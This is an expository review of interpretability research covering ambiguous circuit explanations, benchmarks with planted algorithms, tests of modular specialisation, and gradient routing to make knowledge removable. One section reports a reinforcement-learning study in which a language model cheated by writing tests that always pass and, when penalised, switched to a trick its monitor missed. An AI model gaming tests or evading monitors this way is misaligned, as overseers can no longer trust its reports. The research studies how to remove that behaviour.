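Even with suitable parts and tasks, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Two of the ways to build XOR from simpler steps are:

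- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These algorithms always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas short enough for a network of this type.

They tested two common research strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A computer ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for a logical step that each neuron in the circuit could represent. To see why a neuron can have several interpretations, suppose its activity is as follows:

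| Inputs A and B | Neuron's activity | Read as 1 if above 0.2 | Read as 1 if above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "A or B" with the lower threshold and "A and B" with the higher one. Méloux and colleagues required the interpretations of successive layers to be consistent with one another, but the 85 circuits still had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

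The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps, using the swaps that test for causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The swaps therefore couldn't establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried out its steps. Researchers already knew that an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm to a network, but Méloux and colleagues found these rival explanations by directly searching a network with seven neurons.

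The larger total, 45,543 interpretations, overstates the problem. If a neuron supplies "A or B" to the rest of the network, replacing an activity of 0.4 with 1.1 should make no difference, because both count as 1. The circuit-first strategy did not include this swapping test, and many of its interpretations might have failed it. The 85 circuits may also be compatible with one another, since several sub-networks may each be able to compute XOR. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they all passed the swapping test.

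The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the two middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

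Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease levelled off after four functions. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which do many things, are less ambiguous. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain even one.

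One response is to make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to show that any component it leaves out makes no causal difference. They also recommend combining several kinds of test. Preferring the simplest explanation would not be enough, because it did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

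Researchers could also accept several explanations if all of them help predict and control the network. Williams and colleagues would judge each explanation by its purpose, but that works less well here because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed. "This neuron computes *and*" and "this neuron computes *or*" are therefore competing answers to the same question.

Competition between accounts of a network may sometimes be impossible to settle. Méloux and colleagues compare it to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two accounts agree in every test, researchers can safely assert only what both claim, such as that the output depends on a certain neuron.

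### Transformers with a planted algorithm

Researchers cannot list every explanation of a transformer, but they can build a transformer that follows a known algorithm. A tool called Tracr converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Unlike trained models, the resulting models have mostly zero weights and store nothing in superposition, so a method that works on them might fail on a trained model.

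In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They assigned each step of an algorithm to particular components, then swapped those components' activity between inputs and adjusted the weights until each swap had the effect expected from the algorithm.

Swapping only the assigned components did not prevent other components from influencing the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalised the model whenever swapping an unassigned component changed the answer. The 16 models in their main evaluation eventually passed both kinds of swap every time. But some outputs changed when the researchers set unassigned components to zero. They say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely accurate, though many researchers consider setting activity to zero an unreliable test.

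They then tried five automated ways of finding the planted circuits. One of the best, ACDC, patches a model's connections and discards those that make little difference. Attribution patching approximates this by using gradients to estimate the separate effect of patching each connection, all in one go. Its basic form did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several points between two inputs did about as well as ACDC.

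Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple models will not give faithful results on the most advanced ones. That seems too strong, because they found that the simple models had unusually small gradients, possibly as a result of how they were trained. Small gradients could make a gradient-based method fail on these models even if it works on ordinary ones. Success on these models is also limited evidence that a method will work on a language model, because each does only one small task and a language model does a great many.

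### Comparing planted circuits with ordinary models

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on both kinds of model. They trained one transformer to use a planted circuit to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

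Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so for these Mueller and colleagues measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced the whole model's preference between two answers. On this measure 0 is a perfect match. The table compares some of the methods on the task of choosing a name:

| Method | Finding the planted circuit (1 is best) | Matching GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Matching Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) |
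|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, several points between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, several points between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The best method recovered much of the planted structure, but a method's score on an ordinary model poorly predicted whether it could find a planted circuit. Exact patching matched GPT-2 small most closely but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Information flow routes, a method based on the similarity between what one component writes and what another reads, found the planted circuit as well as one version of attribution patching did, but its circuits matched the ordinary models badly.

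Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of its failures. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, so it can mispredict what happens when many connections change together, as when one attention head compensates for another. The comparison used only one planted circuit, so the ranking of methods could differ for others. But it shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the connections the model uses.

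Mueller and colleagues also used swaps to compare ways of locating variables. Training a direction to match the variable worked best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. For school science questions with four possible answers, the team tested the trained directions on two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. In the best layers, swaps had the predicted effect 84% to 99% of the time in two models. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, the figures were 35% and 65%.

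Nobody built a carry variable into these models, so the low scores could mean either that the method missed one or that the models do not have one. The 65% came from Llama 3.1 8B. Later experiments showed that what looked like a carry variable in that model was not one, so it may well have none.

Researchers have since improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. In the competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped to find circuits, and nonlinear methods substantially improved the scores for locating variables. The second improvement is harder to interpret because a flexible nonlinear method may do some of the computation itself.

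### Deciding whether two models work in the same way

Researchers may be able to tell that two models use the same method without first describing it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They turn this into a practical test:

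1. Make variants of each model by changing components that do not matter to the task.
2. Measure how similar each model's internal activity is to that of its own variant, and to that of the other model.
3. Calculate f, the share of comparisons in which a model is at least as similar to its own variant as to the other model.

The score, which they call congruity, is then

congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|

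If the two models use the same method, each should resemble its own variant more closely about half the time, so f is about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If each model always resembles its own variant more closely, f is 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its members. Using the training method from *InterpBench*, they trained 100 different transformers to implement each algorithm. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The test could therefore distinguish the algorithms and also show that some were more alike than others.

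They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models, another family, on the task of choosing a name. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share a method, researchers could work it out in the small model, where it is easier to study.

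This second experiment is weaker evidence that the test detects a shared method, because models in the same family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activity similar even if their methods differed. A useful control would be a task that both families perform in the same way, where congruity between them should be high. The test also requires researchers to know which components they can change without affecting the method. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from circuits that earlier researchers had found, so mistakes in identifying those circuits could affect the score.

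## Training experiments on when networks divide their labour

Transformers with planted algorithms have separate parts because researchers put them there. Ordinary training does not assign jobs to parts, so if a trained network divides its labour, something about its design or task must be the cause. Researchers can look for that cause by training many networks that differ in one respect and measuring how specialised their parts become.

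A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It has functional modularity if the groups do different jobs. Simon's argument for near-decomposability is a reason to expect structural modularity in evolved systems. Training experiments can test whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity.

### Two modules and two digits

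Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another over several time steps. Each network had two modules. In the main experiment, each module had 25 neurons and received its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct output was the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. For example, the correct output for a 0 and a 3 was 3.

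This task seems ideal for a division of labour. Each module can recognise its own digit and needs the other module only to signal whether the other digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the modules. They measured structural modularity by Q, which is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share we would expect if the connections were random. Let p be the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. For two equal modules with every internal connection present, the share inside modules is 1/(1 + p) and the expected share is 1/2, so

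Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q can therefore never exceed 0.5. With 25 neurons in each module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction:

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.50 |

To measure specialisation, the researchers froze the trained network and trained a probe to read each digit from one module's activity. They rescaled the probe's accuracy so that guessing, at 10%, counted as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1. If a probe read a module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 28%, the rescaled scores would be 0.9 and 0.2, and the module's specialisation would be the difference, 0.7. A network scores 1 if each module specialises completely on a different digit.

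They also measured how much silencing one module reduced a newly trained classifier's accuracy at naming each digit, and how similar a module's activity remained when only one of the two digits changed. Broadly, all three measures showed that networks with Q above 0.4, which researchers would normally call very modular, were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum.

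The table suggests why. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits of information, and saying whether it is odd takes one bit. A network with 69 connections in each direction can easily send the digit's identity, and nothing in its training discourages this.

However, the measures mainly detect what information a module contains. Each image enters only one module, so any information the other module has about it must have come through the connections. The network would therefore score low even if the modules divided the work of recognising the digits and then shared their results. So the main experiment is better evidence that information spreads between modules than that they do the same work.

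### Conditions that favour specialisation

This problem does not arise in a second design, in which both modules saw both digits. The modules specialised less here, and their size had the most effect on specialisation. They began to specialise when they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules had the most effect.

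Specialisation also depended on the task. The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because each digit then carried a lot of information about the other. They specialised more when Béna and Goodman replaced the digits with letters and gave each module a different set.

Networks were more specialised when both modules fed a shared output layer than when each module had its own output and the more confident one gave the answer. In the second arrangement, one module often made all the decisions and so needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context could count as different jobs, although their measures do not detect this difference.

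A module's specialisation could also change within a single trial. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate. When the images were noisy, specialisation kept falling because each time step brought new information worth sharing. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules came to represent it. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about these networks depending on when they measured them.

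Béna and Goodman designed these small networks by hand, but work on other networks also suggests that structure alone is not enough to produce specialisation. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical analysis of simple linear modules, notes that a modular design does not guarantee specialised modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters reduces accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. When groups of neurons instead competed for inputs, they came to respond to different classes of input, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network.

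Another way to encourage specialisation is to penalise two groups of neurons for carrying the same information. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to keep two independent things in memory. The two groups specialised under this penalty, but without it their neurons responded to mixtures of the two things. The groups also developed different functions before their connections separated, so a division of labour can come before the structural separation that we might expect to cause it.

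### Specialisation that nobody built in

Networks can also specialise without built-in modules or special penalties. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues asked whether the human brain might have a separate area for faces because separation is a good way to recognise both faces and objects. They trained networks of the same design to recognise either faces or objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, each network was worse than the other at the task it had not been trained on. Features useful for one task are therefore less useful for the other.

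Dobs and colleagues then trained a single network on both face and object recognition. It developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although they had not reserved any part of it for faces. Removing the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. Other categories separated to different degrees.

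This removal test is better evidence of a division of labour than a unit's preference for faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes selectivity for faces in networks with random weights, so this preference can arise without training. The training experiment shows only that training can separate these tasks, and the brain's face area could have a different origin. One task can also affect the other even when they are separated. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects showed a human-like tendency to see faces in inanimate objects.

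Recognizing faces and recognizing objects are two complete tasks. In a 2019 study, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 related tasks to see whether separate parts of it would handle the sub-capacities that several tasks share. Its units formed clusters, and silencing a cluster impaired only the tasks that required a particular computation.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated what these clusters do by training networks on 15 such tasks. In one task, the network received a direction as input, stored it during a delay and then responded in that direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction.

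A network can remember a direction if its activity settles into a stable state. A ring of such states, one for each direction, can store any direction. Driscoll and colleagues found that both tasks used the same ring. They call it a dynamical motif, meaning a recurring pattern of activity that performs a computation. Other motifs sorted directions into categories or prepared a delayed response.

Silencing the cluster involved in delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The lesion disrupted the network's activity while it was responding but not while it was taking in the direction. This is good evidence that the cluster contributes selectively to a sub-capacity, because the damage appeared at the step where the account predicted it.

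Whether a motif belonged to particular neurons depended on whether the neurons' activity could be negative. When activity could only be positive, the motifs lined up with groups of neurons. When it could also be negative, the tasks shared motifs in a similar way, but the motifs lay along directions across many neurons, and Yang's method could not find them. Two networks can therefore divide a capacity into much the same sub-capacities, even though researchers can localise these by silencing groups of neurons in only one of the networks.

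Driscoll and colleagues found that networks still shared motifs when made nearly ten times as large and trained without noise, although they had expected that small size might be the only reason for sharing. The result counts against Béna and Goodman's suggestion that a network with abundant resources is under no pressure to reuse them. The experiments are hard to compare, because Béna and Goodman measured whether modules kept information separate, while Driscoll and colleagues looked at whether tasks used the same motifs. Driscoll and colleagues' usual training also penalised high activity and large weights, which may encourage reuse even in a large network.

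Other studies have looked for similar organisation in more realistic networks and in brains. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes clusters in networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as most neurons do. How much a cluster mattered to a task could depend strongly on which input channel carried the information. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports recordings from two areas of cortex, which reused the same patterns of activity when an operation was repeated. Individual neurons' responses also departed from a random mixture, as we would expect if groups of neurons had different roles.

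### When networks do not reuse a part

When a task requires the same operation twice, networks often use a different part each time, whereas an engineer would usually build one part and reuse it. In 2020 Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, then searched for the weights that each addition needed. The networks tended to use different weights for the two additions. Béna and Goodman cite this work as evidence that networks with specialised parts do not always combine and reuse them.

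The result contrasts with Driscoll's shared ring and with the feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add a 6 and a 9 in sums, citations and tables. One possible reason is that reuse is harder when inputs arrive in different places. To add both pairs with one part, a network must bring each pair to that part and send each result to the right output. Training can instead improve two separate routes gradually. In Driscoll's networks, all the tasks used the same inputs and outputs, so reuse needed no extra routing.

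A network that adds in two places has localised parts but does not satisfy the localization assumption as a teacher might expect. The teacher lists "adding" as one item, but neither part is exclusive for adding, though each could still be exclusive for adding its own pair.

### Assigning knowledge to chosen weights

Instead of waiting for a division of labour to appear, researchers can impose one. Training normally adjusts every weight according to the gradient of the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments. In its simplest form, the rule for a weight w and a training example z is

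new w = w − (learning rate) × m(z, w) × gradient

where m is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. If texts about viruses may change only a few chosen weights, most of what the model learns from them should end up there. Researchers can then delete those weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, using a version that blocks gradients at a layer's activations. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen part has learned something useful for related texts, it helps to predict them too, so the rest of the network has less need to learn the same thing.

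Absorption matters because nobody can label every relevant text. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with a design that had one MLP for labelled stories about forests and another for everything else. If some forest stories had no label, the second MLP learned about forests from them, so removing the first no longer removed that knowledge from the model. With gradient routing, both parts run on every story, so the part chosen for forests can absorb what the model learns from unlabelled forest stories.

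In their largest test, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model, then deleted these neurons. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by about 1.7 on virology texts and 1.9 on ordinary texts, so the deletion was not selective at first. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for ordinary text. This is evidence that some virology knowledge was in the deleted neurons, but general abilities had also come to depend on them.

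Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this dependence. They blocked gradients at the weights themselves, and switched the chosen part off for some of the ordinary training texts so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. With this part removed, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. It was also slightly worse at general text than an ordinary model, about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less compute.

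Shilov and colleagues also retrained the model on biology to see how easily the knowledge returned. The model took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's performance. A filtered model, trained without biology articles, took 325, and a model that had undergone a standard unlearning method after training took 50. Part of the routed model's small advantage over the filtered one came from its weaker general performance, because in the later stages of retraining it did no better than a filtered model that had been equally weak at the start.

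In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several removable modules, covering subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing one module gave roughly the same result as training on data without that module's subject. A developer can therefore train one model and give different users versions with different abilities.

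### Routing behaviour instead of knowledge

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to cheating. Their largest reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and write a test for each solution. It received a reward if the solution passed, so it could cheat by writing a test that anything would pass. A monitor detected this but no other kind of cheating.

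Ward and colleagues left the original model unchanged and added two sets of new neurons. During training, examples of detected cheating changed only one set, and other examples changed both. The researchers then deleted the set that had learned from detected cheating. Before the deletion, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of puzzles. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When the researchers instead trained both sets on all examples and deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles, so restricting which neurons learned from detected cheating was responsible for much of the improvement.

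Penalising the detected trick made the model stop using it, but the model learned to remove a rule from the test instead, and did so on about 26% of puzzles. With routing, this undetected trick never became common during training, probably because the model was already earning rewards with the detectable one. So the experiment does not show that the deleted neurons absorbed undetected cheating. Tests on a much smaller model are better evidence that they did, because in some of those tests the model used undetectable tricks throughout training and deleting the neurons reduced their use.

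Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate programming examples, half of which involved cheating. After the deletion, it never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when a prompt told it to, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. The results were less clear without such a prompt, and the team trained only one model with each method.

### How much imposed localization leaks

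Knowledge that researchers want to remove can leak into the weights they keep. Shilov and colleagues measured this in models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with a removable part for Spanish. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

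965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the largest model in this test, which had 64 million parameters, when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from unlabelled text in the usual way.

Imposed localization did leak in this test, but only slightly. English and Spanish may be easier to separate than biology and medicine, and the trend from 8 million to 64 million parameters may not continue in models thousands of times larger. The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text changed the Spanish part much more than English text did, but both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests.

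Useful abilities can also leak into the part that researchers delete. This happened in the virology experiment, and Ward and colleagues suggest it is one reason their method often did worse than penalties on the intended task. Training the model with the removable part switched off helps to prevent this leakage. Without such training, performance in two of Ward's six small test environments fell almost to zero.

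### Finding a division of labour and making one

Dobs and colleagues removed units from their vision network to test whether training had separated face processing from object processing. Shilov and colleagues had imposed the separation themselves, so removing the biology part tested whether their method had worked, and its success is no evidence that ordinary language models keep biology in one place.

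Researchers can impose a division that a network would have little reason to develop. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images. They used routing and a penalty that encouraged specialisation to make one half of the numbers represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9. The shapes of the digits don't suggest this grouping, and a network trained on either group alone could rebuild the other well. After routing, the half meant for 5 to 9 contained almost no information about 0 to 4.

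Imposed localization does show that a network can work well when certain knowledge has its own part. If biology depended on the same machinery as everything else, confining it to a few weights should damage the rest of the model or leave much of the biology outside them. The modest loss of performance in the Wikipedia experiment suggests that much biological knowledge is separable, at least in a small model that mostly stores facts.

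### Sparse weights and localised hardware

Researchers can also make a model easier to divide without deciding in advance what each part will do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's components severely impaired performance on its task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

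This training makes the path for each task shorter, but two tasks can still use the same components. For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but reduces the model's abilities. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Still, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

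A more radical proposal is to change the hardware. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that modern chips lead to tangled networks because they can move large amounts of information quickly. If communication were slow and limited, engineers would have to design models that did more computation locally and combined less information from distant parts. The paper compares several possible technologies, including chemical and molecular machines, but no model was trained on any of them, so it has no results on what removing a part would do or how much performance would suffer.

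They cite a precedent by Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark, who gave each neuron an imaginary position and penalised long connections during training. The networks became more modular and easier to interpret with little loss of performance, though only on small tasks.

The experiments with two modules give some support to the hardware proposal, because modules specialised when they had very few connections. But modules with 69 connections in each direction remained only weakly specialised on a task that required them to exchange one bit. Slower hardware may therefore have to restrict communication to little more than the task needs, and engineers rarely know that amount before training a model.
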